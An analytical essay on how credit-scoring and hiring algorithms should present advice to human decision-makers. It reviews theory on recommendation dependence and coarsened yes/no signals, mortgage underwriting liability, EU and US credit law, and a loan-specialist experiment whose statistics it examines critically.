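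*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* proves that if officers face no penalty when the model makes no recommendation, some policy for choosing when to recommend does at least as well as either the officer or the model alone. If the model never recommends, the result is the officer's own. If it always recommends, the result is at least as good as the model's, because an officer with correct beliefs and an inflated cutoff overrides it only when doing so improves the expected outcome. This second step fails for officers who misread the score. If an officer misreads it because of automation neglect, a personal cost of overriding might even help by pushing her back towards a model she undervalues. The paper makes a similar point about officers who weigh the two types of error differently from the lender.

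The best way to display a risk signal depends on what is wrong with the officer's decisions. A yes/no signal can improve the decisions of an officer who gives the model too little weight, but worsen those of an officer who already feels bound by its advice.

If the lender must make a recommendation for every applicant, it can still issue the distorting one, "deny," less often. In the paper's worked example, the officer and the model each have a risk signal between 0 and 1, and the borrower defaults exactly when the two add up to 1 or more. When wrong approvals and wrong denials are equally harmful and departing from a recommendation adds no loss, the model should recommend denial for half of applicants, and 12.5% of final decisions are wrong. If a wrong approval after a "deny" is four times as harmful, the error rate rises to about 14.8% under the paper's formulas. Cutting "deny" recommendations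 to about 42% of applicants lowers it only to 14.4%. Adding a third, neutral message, which lets the model withhold a recommendation, lowers it much further, to about 9.1%.

Withholding a score works only if a blank means the loan could go either way. A lender with an 86% cutoff would therefore need to withhold scores near 86%, not near 50%. If most withheld scores are well below the cutoff, officers will learn to read a blank as "deny". The theory also implies that a lender who shows the full score shouldn't print "approve" or "deny" beside it, because the word adds pressure but no information.

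### A hiring game with selective advice

McLaughlin and Spiess's theory paper contains no experiment, but they later ran one on a related question, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024). They recruited 1,083 people online to make 25 hiring decisions each. Every hypothetical applicant was either good or bad. Participants saw which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only a personality type, labeled A to E. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who used either piece of information perfectly, without the other, would be right 76% of the time.

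Participants without advice got 69.5% right. The other four groups received advice that differed in two ways. First, the algorithm gave some groups the recommendation it would follow by itself, while for others the researchers tuned it to the sales and communications applicants, assuming people would handle the engineers without help. This tuning changed the advice for type E from "hire" to "don't hire". Second, some versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

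| Correct hiring decisions | Advice on every applicant | Silent on types B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's own best decision | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Tuned to the uncertain jobs | 81.6% | 80.1% |

Tuning the advice helped whether or not some recommendations were withheld. Withholding some recommendations added 2.6 points with the plain advice but none with the tuned advice, where the small drop was within the margin of error. Someone reasoning perfectly with the tuned advice that withheld some recommendations would have made one mistake in 25, so participants missed most of its potential gain. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that the more complicated rule hurt participants' performance.

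People using the plain version only matched the algorithm working alone, while people using the other three versions beat both the algorithm and unaided people. This complementarity appeared in a game designed so that the person and the algorithm each had something the other lacked. About 35% of those who began the survey failed a comprehension question and never took part. The rest could consult a chart showing exactly how job, personality and quality were related, which no loan officer has.

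The game is also weak evidence about the fear of overriding. Participants earned the same bonus for a correct decision whether or not they had followed the advice, and nobody reviewed their mistakes. They departed from the plain advice on about 20% of decisions and from the tuned version on about 26%, often rightly, to hire engineers. To measure *a* and *b*, an experiment would have to vary what happens to people who override the advice and turn out to be wrong.

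Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's summary, withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get. If a lender stopped giving recommendations on borderline files, officers might therefore follow the remaining recommendations more closely, which would help only if those recommendations were sound.

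### When the officer pays for the second look

An officer can also depart from a recommendation by investigating before she decides, which takes time. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that holds a calibrated score and sends advice to a person who makes the final decision. The person can pay to open a review, and the two share the losses from wrong decisions. Because a review has a startup cost, the provider does best by designing its advice around the beliefs at which the person starts or stops reviewing, and it gains nothing from fine distinctions elsewhere on the scale.

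Advice designed this way can serve the provider at the officer's expense. Suppose a wrong decision costs the officer 80 and the provider 20, and a review costs the officer 30 and always reveals whether the applicant would repay. One applicant has a 20% chance of repaying and another an 80% chance. If the officer knew these probabilities, she would deny the first and approve the second without a review, because her expected loss on each is 16, less than the cost of a review. The provider's expected loss on each would be 4.

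The provider can avoid that loss by labeling both applicants "uncertain". Their average chance of repaying is 50%, so the officer now faces an expected loss of 40 and pays for two reviews. The total cost per applicant is 30, compared with 20 if the officer simply acted on the score. These numbers are invented, but Yang derives the general result from a model in which nobody is biased or afraid of blame. Advice can group together applicants from opposite sides of the approval cutoff, which can leave the person and the algorithm doing worse together than the better of them would alone.

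The remedy in Yang's model is to shift liability towards the person who decides. In the example, a provider that bears none of the losses gains nothing from prompting reviews. This remedy seems to conflict with the theory of recommendation dependence, in which the officer is already penalised too heavily for errors. The two are compatible if her liability is the same whether or not she followed the recommendation, because the distortion in recommendation dependence comes from the difference between those cases.

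Yang's result gives a lender that buys scores from an outside vendor a reason to ask who chose the categories. A "medium risk" band might mark the files that are worth an officer's time, or the ones the vendor would prefer someone else to check.

### Mortgage recommendations and who bears the loss

In US mortgage lending, contracts attach different consequences to following a recommendation and departing from it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each run an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter returns one of four results: Approve/Eligible, Approve/Ineligible, Refer with Caution, or Out of Scope. "Approve" and "Refer with Caution" concern the borrower's credit risk, and "Eligible" means the loan also fits Fannie Mae's other purchase rules. Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor reports credit risk and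 eligibility separately, with a risk class of Accept or Caution and a finding on whether Freddie Mac can buy the loan.

A lender that sells a mortgage promises the buyer that the loan meets its standards, and may have to buy the loan back if the promise proves false. After an Approve/Eligible recommendation, Fannie Mae waives much of the promise about the borrower's creditworthiness if the lender entered accurate data and met the conditions in the findings. Freddie Mac gives similar relief on loans in the Accept class. After a Refer with Caution or Caution result, the lender can't sell the loan based on the automated result. It has to underwrite the loan manually, under rules that are stricter in several respects, and take responsibility for its own judgment.

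This closely resembles the extra loss *a*. When a borrower defaults after an approval, the lender is partly protected only if it followed the system. The match isn't exact, because the lender has to repurchase the loan only if the buyer finds a breach, though a default makes a review more likely.

Neither company charges a lender for refusing someone the system approved, so *b* is close to zero apart from the lost business and any fair-lending complaint. This suggests that lenders will add restrictions more readily than they relax them, and Bhutta and colleagues observed lenders imposing tougher standards than the automated system's. That observation is weak support, because lenders have other reasons for caution, including the cost of servicing delinquent loans. The contracts also bind the lender, not the officer, so how much of the exposure she feels depends on how her employer treats overrides.

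### What the law asks of a score and its reader

European law, however, gives lenders some reason not to follow a score too closely. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

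Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't by itself take a score outside Article 22. If officers nearly always follow the score, the agency producing it needs one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and must provide the safeguards attached to it. The Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. Showing officers a number instead of a verdict doesn't avoid Article 22 either, since SCHUFA's product was a probability value.

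The EU AI Act lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. That listing does not cover scores for companies. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment delayed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

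Article 14 warns against relying on a system too much but not against relying on it too little. It gives the officer the power to override a recommendation but doesn't protect her if the override goes wrong. A bank could give every officer an override button and still discipline those whose overrides end in default. The recommendation-dependence model predicts that few officers would then use it.

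In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score. For lenders who combine scores with judgment, the official commentary requires the reasons to come from the factors scored if the score alone led to the denial. If the applicant passed the score and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a "gray band" that called for an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from both.

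The duty to give reasons comes from the statute, so the regulator can't abolish it by withdrawing guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B in November 2025, but they concerned other parts of the rule, mainly disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

None of these three bodies of law in itself bars a lender from showing its officers a number, a yes/no signal or nothing at all on borderline files, but they do affect what else the lender needs. An officer who sees only a "no" can't explain a denial from that display, so a US lender needs a separate record of the factors behind the score. A European lender would need to know how often its officers depart from the signal, and whether they can do so without personal repercussions.

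## An experiment with loan specialists and what it found on accuracy

The theory leaves open whether one yes/no threshold, fixed in advance for all applicants, leads to better decisions than the full score. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this between October 3 and November 4, 2024, with 149 people who had worked in US lending. They got about 74% of their decisions right with a yes/no signal that used a threshold of 50, compared with 70% with the full score and 68% with no model.

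### Fifty decisions under five formats

The participants were loan officers, underwriters and processors with at least one year of experience and an average of 12 years. About 64% came through LinkedIn and Indeed, 9% through the freelancing site Upwork, and 26% through Prolific, a website for paid studies. About a third had worked at a bank or credit union.

Each specialist judged real Home Credit applications, cut down to eight numbers: the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and months in their current job, and three outside credit scores. After ten practice applications without help, they judged ten under each of five formats, in random order. For each application, they estimated the chance that the applicant would pay on time, then approved or denied the loan. They earned ten cents for each correct decision, plus a flat payment of $16 to $40 for the survey.

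In one format, the specialists saw only the application. In another, they also saw the model's score from 0 to 100. The other three added a yes/no signal with a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. The signal showed only which side of the threshold the score was on, and was not a recommendation to approve. A yes at 50 was nearly equivalent to one, though, because 50 was the threshold for approving loans using the model alone. A yes at 30 was less useful because it included applicants with a score of 40, who would probably not repay on time.

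Before starting, specialists learned what share of applicants repay and how well they themselves had done in practice. They also learned what data the model had trained on, how accurate it was, and how its scores differed between repayers and defaulters. The instructions stated that the model had access to every detail on the application. The specialists could reopen this briefing at any time.

Dreyfuss and Hoong don't explain how they arrived at the stated repayment rate of 66%. It may be the share of repaid loans in a small set of applications. Their regressions include a control for each application, and the published fit statistics, which depend partly on the number of controls, imply that the experiment used only about fifty different applications. If there were 50, then 33 repaid loans would give a rate of 66%. The researchers might still have chosen the mix of good and bad loans, so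 we can't infer from this rate how often Home Credit's customers repay.

### Accuracy and time

| What specialists saw | Correct decisions | Points below yes/no at 50 | Points below, adjusted for application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Probability score | 69.8% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Yes/no at 30 | 68.8% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Yes/no at 50 | 73.8% | – | – |
| Yes/no at 70 | 66.6% | 7.2 | 5.8 |

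Without the model, the specialists were right only 1.8 percentage points more often than if they had approved everyone, which would have been right 66% of the time. They may have been limited more by having only eight figures on each applicant than by a lack of skill.

Adding the score raised accuracy by another 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. The yes/no signal at 50 did clearly better than no model, but its 4.0-point lead over the score is less certain. The published standard error of 1.7 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points.

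Part of that gap came from chance differences in which applications appeared under each format. The last column of the table removes these differences by comparing decisions on the same application, which reduces the gap to 2.9 points, with a range of about 0.2 to 5.6.

Simplifying the score helped only when the signal was set at the model-only threshold, as Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted in their registered plan. Specialists who saw the signal at 30 did about as well as those with no model, and those who saw it at 70 did barely better than if they had approved everyone.

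Decisions with the signal at 50 took 42.6 seconds on average, about three seconds (7%) less than with the score. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that a yes or no takes less effort to interpret than a number. But they didn't design the study to detect differences in time, and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The applications also fit on one screen, and saving three seconds would matter little to an officer who spends an hour on a mortgage file.

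### How much of the shortfall the signal removed

Someone who followed the score perfectly would have been right 82% of the time, 12.2 points more than the specialists who saw the score. A gain of 4.0 points closes about a third of that gap, and the adjusted gain of 2.9 points would close about a quarter. Dreyfuss and Hoong claim 40% in their introduction. They also write that the signal closes more than half the gap between specialists with no model and the 82% benchmark, but 6.0 points out of 14.2 is 42%.

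Both of the larger claims fit a table in the paper's appendix, which gives accuracy as 74.9% with the signal at 50, 69.9% with the score and 67.9% with no model. Judging by the number of decisions in related tables, this table leaves out about a fifth of the decisions that specialists made with the model's help. The missing decisions are probably the ones where specialists didn't have to record their own estimate before seeing the model's signal, which were also about a fifth of cases.

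If so, the missing decisions show no advantage for the yes/no signal. Subtracting the appendix figures from the full results leaves about 69% correct with either format. There are fewer than 300 of these decisions per format, so the margin of error is seven or eight points either way, and a real gain of four points could easily go undetected. The question matters for lenders because an officer who first writes down a number may hold on to it more firmly, which would give the signal more to correct. Dreyfuss and Hoong checked that recording an estimate first didn't change the average approval rate or the average final estimate, but they didn't report whether it changed the benefit of the yes/no signal.

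### Gains in the middle of the scale

The same appendix breaks accuracy down by the model's score, including scores that the specialists never saw.

| Model's score | Application only | Probability score | Yes/no at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34–66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67–100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |

Specialists who saw the yes/no signal were more accurate than those who saw the score, by 8.4 points in the middle band and about three points in each of the others. According to the theory, most corrections happen in the middle band. In that band, specialists who saw the score were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the application, although that difference could be due to chance.

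The theory also predicts new mistakes at the extremes, such as denying an applicant who scores 90. Accuracy did not fall overall in either outer band. But the bands are wide, so better decisions at 70 could offset a few mistaken denials at 90, and the three-point gains are small enough to be due to chance.

No applicant who scored 33 or less repaid on time, and Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude that specialists should never approve anyone with a low enough score. But the experiment seems to include only five or six different applications in that range. Even if one in five such applicants normally repays, it wouldn't be surprising for all five or six to default.

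The signal did not improve accuracy for specialists who started out firmly against an applicant. When they first put the chance of repayment at 33% or less, they were right about 58% or 59% of the time under all three formats.

### Whether the result would hold up

Dreyfuss and Hoong don't say how they calculated their standard errors. The published values match what one gets by treating all 7,450 decisions as independent. The decisions weren't independent, because each specialist made fifty of them and many specialists judged each application.

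The repeated decisions by each specialist probably have little effect on the standard error of the four-point gap. Every specialist used every format, so differences in general skill cancel out. Even if the true gain varied between specialists with a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error would rise only from 1.7 to about 1.9.

The small number of applications is a bigger problem. If the gain varied by the same amount between applications, the standard error of the adjusted gap would rise from 1.4 to about 2.0 points, and the 2.9-point gap would no longer be statistically significant. Both the theory and the score bands suggest that the gain varies between applications. The result is therefore better evidence about how other specialists would judge these fifty applications than about how the format would perform on new applications.

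The source of the participants may matter too. Dreyfuss and Hoong repeated the analysis with only the recruits from LinkedIn and Indeed, who are the most likely to be working professionals. The raw gap between the signal at 50 and the score stayed at 4.0 points, but the adjusted gap fell to 1.8 points, which isn't statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample. That is part of the reason, since a gap of 2.9 points would also have missed significance in a group of that size, but the estimate also shrank. The signal's advantage over no model remained, at 5.6 points after adjustment.

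The formats appeared in random order, so the researchers could compare them separately for the first ten decisions, the second ten, and so on. In all five positions, the specialists were more accurate with the signal at 50 than with the score, although none of the five differences was significant on its own. So the advantage doesn't seem to depend on practice with the other formats.

The researchers also committed to their two main comparisons in advance, which left them less room to pick a favorable one afterwards. The AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists record planned trials, shows that they cut the intended sample from 300 to 150 on September 30, just before the experiment began, so they didn't stop early because the results looked good. On October 21, partway through, they updated the plan to add stricter screening for Prolific recruits. The plan also called for dropping people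 who failed attention and time checks, but the paper doesn't report how many were dropped.

The registration shows what the researchers expected to find. In *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) used the words "we show" to claim that coarsened signals can improve decisions, although the entry still listed the trial as "in development". They may have been referring to pilot studies they had already run.

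### Hiding the number or marking the cutoff

The yes/no signal hides the score, but its cutoff of 50 also marks the point where the right decision changes from deny to approve. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. Specialists who saw a score of 55 could have worked out that it favored approval, but the screen didn't mark the cutoff for them.

A format that showed the number together with the words "above 50" would have separated the effect of hiding the number from the effect of marking the cutoff. If specialists did just as well with it, a lender could keep the detail and add the cutoff. If they did worse, the benefit would come from hiding the number, as the theory of coarsening holds. The signals at 30 and 70 can't separate the two effects because they hide the number and also put the cutoff in the wrong place.

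The briefings also differed between formats. Specialists learned the threshold and performance of a yes/no signal, but for the score they learned the average score of repayers and of defaulters, which may be harder to use. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gain from the signal at 50, since the signals at 30 and 70 came with the same kind of briefing and didn't help.

### From the experiment to a working lender

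The experiment's most important difference from ordinary lending is that wrongly approving a loan cost the same as wrongly rejecting one. Dreyfuss and Hoong chose equal payments so that the specialists would aim for accuracy, and their theory allows for unequal costs. But the experiment tested no threshold above 70, so it can't show how a signal would work for a lender that needs an 86% chance of repayment. Such a lender would lose money on many of the approvals that the experiment counted as correct.

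The specialists also had no information that the model lacked. Dreyfuss and Hoong confirmed this in their data, finding that the specialists' own estimates didn't help predict who repaid once the score was taken into account. They argue that this situation is increasingly realistic, because lenders' models now use hundreds of variables and could even process video of an interview. But it meant that following the score more closely could only improve accuracy on average. If a loan officer had learned something important in a phone call, a yes/no signal might lead them to give it too little weight, and this experiment couldn't have detected that harm. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the model lacks.

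Outcomes are known only for applicants who received loans from Home Credit. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that the model was trained on the same kind of applicant, so its scores suit the applications in the experiment. They accept that the results might differ for a wider pool, but only if the difference in specialists' responses to the formats depends on the kind of applicant, which they consider unlikely. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this, because the yes/no signal's advantage was larger for middling scores than for high or low ones. The gain could therefore be larger for a lender with more borderline applicants and smaller for one with mostly safe applicants. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that a lender could correct for the difference using its own records, including data on people it turned down.

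The loans were also hypothetical. A mistake cost a specialist ten cents, and no supervisor reviewed it. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the cost of an error doesn't depend on what the model signaled, and they acknowledge that this doesn't hold for mortgages that lenders resell. Officers who fear blame for ignoring a "no" from the model might follow it more often than these specialists did.

The July 2025 version is still a working paper and contains some minor errors. The introduction gives the number of specialists as 150 instead of 149. Several appendix tables label correct approvals as correct denials, which would mean that specialists correctly denied about half of all applicants. That is impossible because only 34% defaulted. The mislabeling doesn't affect the accuracy figures, which count both kinds of correct decision together.

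## Approval rates, overrides and differences between specialists

Across all five formats, the loan specialists in the experiment approved 67% of applications, about the same as the share of applicants who repay. The yes/no signal at 50, which led to the most accurate decisions, changed the approval rate by only a few percentage points but had more effect on which applicants got a loan.

### How many loans, and which ones

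The appendix to Dreyfuss and Hoong's paper gives enough detail to calculate approval rates for three of the formats. It again seems to leave out about a fifth of decisions for the score and the signal.

| Model's score | Application only | Probability score | Yes/no at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| 34–66 | 59% | 52% | 60% |
| 67–100 | 77% | 87% | 86% |
| All | 64% | 66% | 69% |

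Part of the rise in the bottom row is due to chance, because the applicants assessed with the yes/no signal happened to have slightly higher scores. With the same mix of scores in every format, the totals would be about 64%, 66% and 68%. The last two are too close to tell apart.

Showing specialists the score raised their approval rate for the strongest applicants by about 10 percentage points and lowered it for everyone else by about 6. These changes largely offset each other, so a lender that tracked only its overall approval rate would see almost no effect.

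Results with the signal and the score differed most in the middle band. With the signal, specialists approved 73% of the applicants in that band who went on to repay, compared with 58% with the score. With either format, they approved about 43% of those who defaulted. The signal therefore helped specialists approve more of the good loans without approving a larger share of the bad ones.

### Why a yes at 70 means more than a yes at 30

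Raising the threshold makes a yes stronger evidence of repayment and a no weaker evidence of default. Among the experiment's applicants, about 74% of those who scored above 33 repaid, compared with 84% of those who scored above 66. Nobody who scored 33 or less repaid, but 45% of those who scored 66 or less did. A no therefore meant almost certain default when the threshold was near 30, but only slightly worse than even odds of repayment when it was near 70.

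As the threshold rose from 30 to 50 to 70, specialists' approval rates increased after both yes and no signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude that specialists took the threshold into account.

But the same pattern would appear if specialists ignored the signal, because applicants who score above 70 also have stronger applications than those who score above 30. The pattern did appear among specialists who saw only the application.

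| Applicants' scores | Approved, application only | Approved, probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Above 33 | 70% | 72% |
| Above 66 | 77% | 87% |
| 33 or less | 19% | 13% |
| 66 or less | 49% | 43% |

A better test would compare decisions on the same application, such as one with a score of 80, when it came with a yes based on a threshold of 30 and with a yes based on a threshold of 70. The random assignment of applications to formats makes this comparison possible, but the paper doesn't report it.

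### Fewer false denials

With the score, specialists wrongly denied 15.2 applicants per 100 decisions and wrongly approved 14.9. With the yes/no signal at 50, those numbers fell to 11.7 and 13.3. About two-thirds of the improvement came from fewer false denials. The drop in false approvals is small enough to be due to chance.

The lender in the earlier example earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, so avoiding 3.5 false denials is worth 35, while avoiding 1.6 false approvals is worth about 95. The experiment's finding on false denials is firmer than its finding on false approvals, but each false denial costs this lender less.

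The specialists' first estimates, which they recorded before seeing the model's output, show where the errors occurred. Each cell below gives the number of false denials, then false approvals, per 100 decisions.

| First estimate of repayment | Application only | Probability score | Yes/no at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 40.8 / 0.8 | 35.4 / 5.7 | 39.7 / 2.0 |
| 34–66 | 20.3 / 14.9 | 19.0 / 14.7 | 12.9 / 14.3 |
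| 67–100 | 1.3 / 22.9 | 3.7 / 18.4 | 1.5 / 15.7 |

The signal helped most when specialists were unsure. In the middle row, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with the signal than with the score, and nearly all of the gain came from fewer false denials. When specialists began with a high opinion of the applicant, the signal mainly reduced false approvals.

When specialists began with a low opinion of an applicant, they changed their minds more often after seeing the score than after seeing the signal, as the theory predicts. They approved 15% of these applicants with the score and 9% with the signal. But more than a third of the applicants approved with the score defaulted, which cancelled most of the benefit.

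Dreyfuss and Hoong also observe that specialists were better at approving applicants than at denying them, which they link to training that teaches loan staff to look for strong applicants instead of weak ones. Without the model, 76% of approvals and 53% of denials were right. However, because most people repay, someone who approved 64% of applicants at random would be right on about 65% of approvals and 35% of denials, so the gap between the specialists' figures is poor evidence of a difference in skill.

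### What the decision boundaries show about overrides

To see how specialists combined the score with their own opinion, Dreyfuss and Hoong plotted every decision made with the score, with the specialist's first estimate on one axis and the model's score on the other. At each point, they estimated the chance of approval by averaging nearby decisions, then drew a line where that chance was 50%.

This line was much steeper than the correct one, which was flat at a score of about 50 because the specialists' opinions added no useful information beyond the score. Specialists who liked an application often approved it despite a score below 50, and those who disliked one often denied it despite a score above 50. They under-relied on the score by giving too much weight to their own opinions.

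With the yes/no signal at 50, the typical specialist followed the signal if their first estimate was between about 40 and 90. Below 40 they denied the loan even after a yes, and above 90 they approved it even after a no. Without any signal, most specialists switched from deny to approve at about 50. So a yes changed the typical decision only for estimates between 40 and 50, while a no changed it for estimates between 50 and 90. Specialists seem to have been much more willing to follow a no than a yes. The signal could still have prevented many false denials if a lot of first estimates were just below 50.

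The published percentages also allow a count of overrides on clear cases, where the score was at least 67 or at most 33. With the signal at 50, specialists overrode the model in 104 of 779 of these decisions, and 87 of those overrides were mistakes. With the score, they overrode it in 95 of 742, and 83 were mistakes. Both rates are about 13%, compared with 22% for specialists who couldn't see the model's output.

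The two formats therefore reduced disagreement on clear cases by about the same amount. Hiding the number didn't make specialists generally more obedient.

### Who gained from the signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong compared the gains of different groups of specialists. The table shows how many points more accurate each group was with the yes/no signal at 50, after adjusting for differences between applications.

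| Group | Specialists | Gain over no model | Gain over the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 62 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Women | 87 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Less experience | 84 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| More experience | 65 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Thought they had less private information | 76 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Thought they had more private information | 73 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

These comparisons are exploratory, because the researchers split the specialists in ten ways, none of them among their registered main comparisons. The gain over having no model differed significantly between groups only for gender. If no real differences existed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

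Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that men may be more willing to use AI advice, as some other research has found. They rule out a difference in starting accuracy, which they put at 64–65% for both sexes. But in the simple averages in their appendix, men started behind women and caught up. Accuracy was 65% for men and 70% for women without the model, and 75% for both with the signal.

The discrepancy seems to come from how the paper calculates starting accuracy. Its figures match the sum of two numbers from a regression with a separate control for each application. That sum reflects accuracy on a single reference application, not the group's average.

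The same problem affects the claim that less experienced specialists started 8 points behind. Their simple average without the model was 67.4%, against 68.5% for the more experienced group. On this measure, the more experienced group gained slightly more from the signal, 8.3 points compared with 6.2. The evidence that less experienced specialists benefit most is therefore very weak.

Perceived private information is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it after the ten decisions with the score. Specialists estimated how many of 100 future decisions they would get right with the application, with the score, and with both. Their answers might have depended on whether they had just found the score helpful, so the measure may partly reflect how well they had used the model.

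#### The bias puzzles

Two puzzles about bicycles measured automation neglect, which means giving the model too little weight. In both, one in ten bikes is defective, and an inspector who is right 75% of the time flags one as defective. Specialists estimated the chance that the flagged bike was defective, first with a human inspector and then with an AI machine of the same accuracy. The correct answer is 25% both times. A lower answer for the machine than for the human indicates automation neglect.

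Specialists with lower relative trust in the machine did 4.4 points better with the signal than with the score. Those with higher trust did 2.7 points worse, though that loss could be due to chance. This pattern fits the idea that coarsening helps people who undervalue the model.

However, the median split put 113 specialists in the low-trust group and only 36 in the high-trust group, so many must have tied at the median. If those who tied gave the same answer for the human and the machine, most of the "neglect" group may have shown no neglect. The paper also reports a standard error of 1.7 points for the difference between the groups, but combining the standard errors of the two separate estimates gives about 3.4, which makes the result only barely significant.

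Results from two other puzzles are also unclear. The first asked specialists to update a probability after seeing a colored chip drawn from a bag. The paper's discussion treats low scores as over-updating, but by the formula in its appendix, they mean updating too little. The paper appears to make a similar reversal for the second puzzle, which measured base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. The gain over working without a model did not differ significantly by score on either puzzle.

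### Which format specialists chose

For the last two decisions in the experiment, 69 of the 149 specialists chose to see the probability score, 45 chose a yes/no signal with a threshold they could set, and 35 chose no model. Those who chose no model were somewhat older, averaging 47 years, compared with 44 for those who chose the score and 42 for those who chose the signal. Of those who chose no model, 40% had never used AI before, compared with 17% of the score group and 22% of the signal group.

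About 25% of women and 21% of men declined AI, which gives little support to the idea that women gained less because they didn't want it. Of the men, 53% chose the number, compared with 41% of women.

Specialists also stated how much of their ten-cent bonus per decision they would give up for each format, and the researchers picked one of these choices at random and carried it out.

| Format chosen | Average offer for yes/no signal | Average offer for score |
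|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.8 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Yes/no signal | 3.8 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Probability score | 3.1 cents | 2.5 cents |

Even the people who chose the score offered slightly more for the signal, so the two measures of preference are inconsistent. The offers were also far too high for the accuracy gained. When a correct answer pays 10 cents, a signal that raises accuracy by 6 points is worth 0.6 cents per decision. To justify an offer of 3.8 cents, it would have to raise accuracy by 38 points. Specialists may have greatly overestimated the model, or they may have valued feeling less uncertain.

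Specialists did not reliably choose the format that had worked best for them. Among those who had been most accurate with one of the yes/no signals, half chose the probability score and only 31% chose a yes/no signal. However, each person made just ten decisions per format, so which one worked best was partly a matter of luck, and specialists did not have to choose the format that had earned them the most.

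Many of the specialists who chose a yes/no signal set its threshold above 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to their training, which emphasizes finding strong applicants. A high threshold would also make sense as a habit from ordinary lending, where a default usually costs more than a good loan earns, but it was a poor choice in the experiment, where both errors cost the same. A lender that lets officers choose their own cutoffs should therefore check that those cutoffs reflect its own costs, not those of a previous employer.

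### Personal thresholds

Specialists varied widely in how they used the model, so different thresholds might suit different specialists. Those who deny too readily may need a threshold of 70, which gives a stronger yes, while those who approve too readily may need a threshold of 30, which gives a stronger no.

Dreyfuss and Hoong built a statistical model of each specialist to estimate the possible gain. The model adds three quantities: the specialist's own estimate of the chance of repayment, a general tendency to approve or deny, and a weight that applies when the signal is yes. The modelled specialist approves if the total plus random noise is at least zero.

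For example, a leaning of −90 and a weight of 50 reproduce the typical behavior with the signal at 50. If the specialist puts an applicant at 45, they approve the loan after a yes (45 − 90 + 50 = 5) and deny it after a no (45 − 90 = −45). They also approve an applicant they put at 95, even after a no (95 − 90 = 5).

Ten decisions per format are too few to estimate these quantities for each person separately. A specialist who would get 70% right in the long run could easily get six or eight out of ten. The model is therefore hierarchical, meaning that it draws each person's estimates towards those of specialists with similar characteristics, and more strongly when that person's own data are less informative. It also uses details of the application and the specialist to fill in any first estimates the specialist didn't record.

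The researchers then simulated each specialist's decisions on 1,000 other applications and picked the threshold with the highest predicted accuracy. About 55% of specialists stayed at 50, 30% moved to 70 and 15% moved to 30. The predicted gain averaged 2.5 points across all specialists.

Since more than half of them would see no change, the others would have to gain about 5.6 points each. That is a lot to expect from switching to thresholds that reduced average accuracy by 5 and 7 points in the experiment. Gains that large could occur if people differ enough, but the paper gives no margin of error for the prediction and doesn't test it on decisions the model hadn't used.

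*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a more aggressive way to adapt to a loan manager's bias. In its example, an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, but the manager would treat that figure as 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit displays 94% instead, which the manager treats as 80%. Personal thresholds don't require a false number, because "above 70" is still true when the lender picked 70 to suit one officer. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat avoiding deception as a requirement. An officer who discovered that the displayed probabilities were false would also have good reason to stop trusting them, which would defeat the correction.

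### Experiment II

To test personal thresholds, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment with 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors. In the first stage, all of them make decisions under five formats, and the researchers use the results to set personal thresholds. In the second stage, the researchers randomly assign half the specialists to their personal thresholds, a quarter to the universal threshold from the theory, and a quarter to the format that ranked first or second on average in the first stage. The main outcome is accuracy in the second stage.

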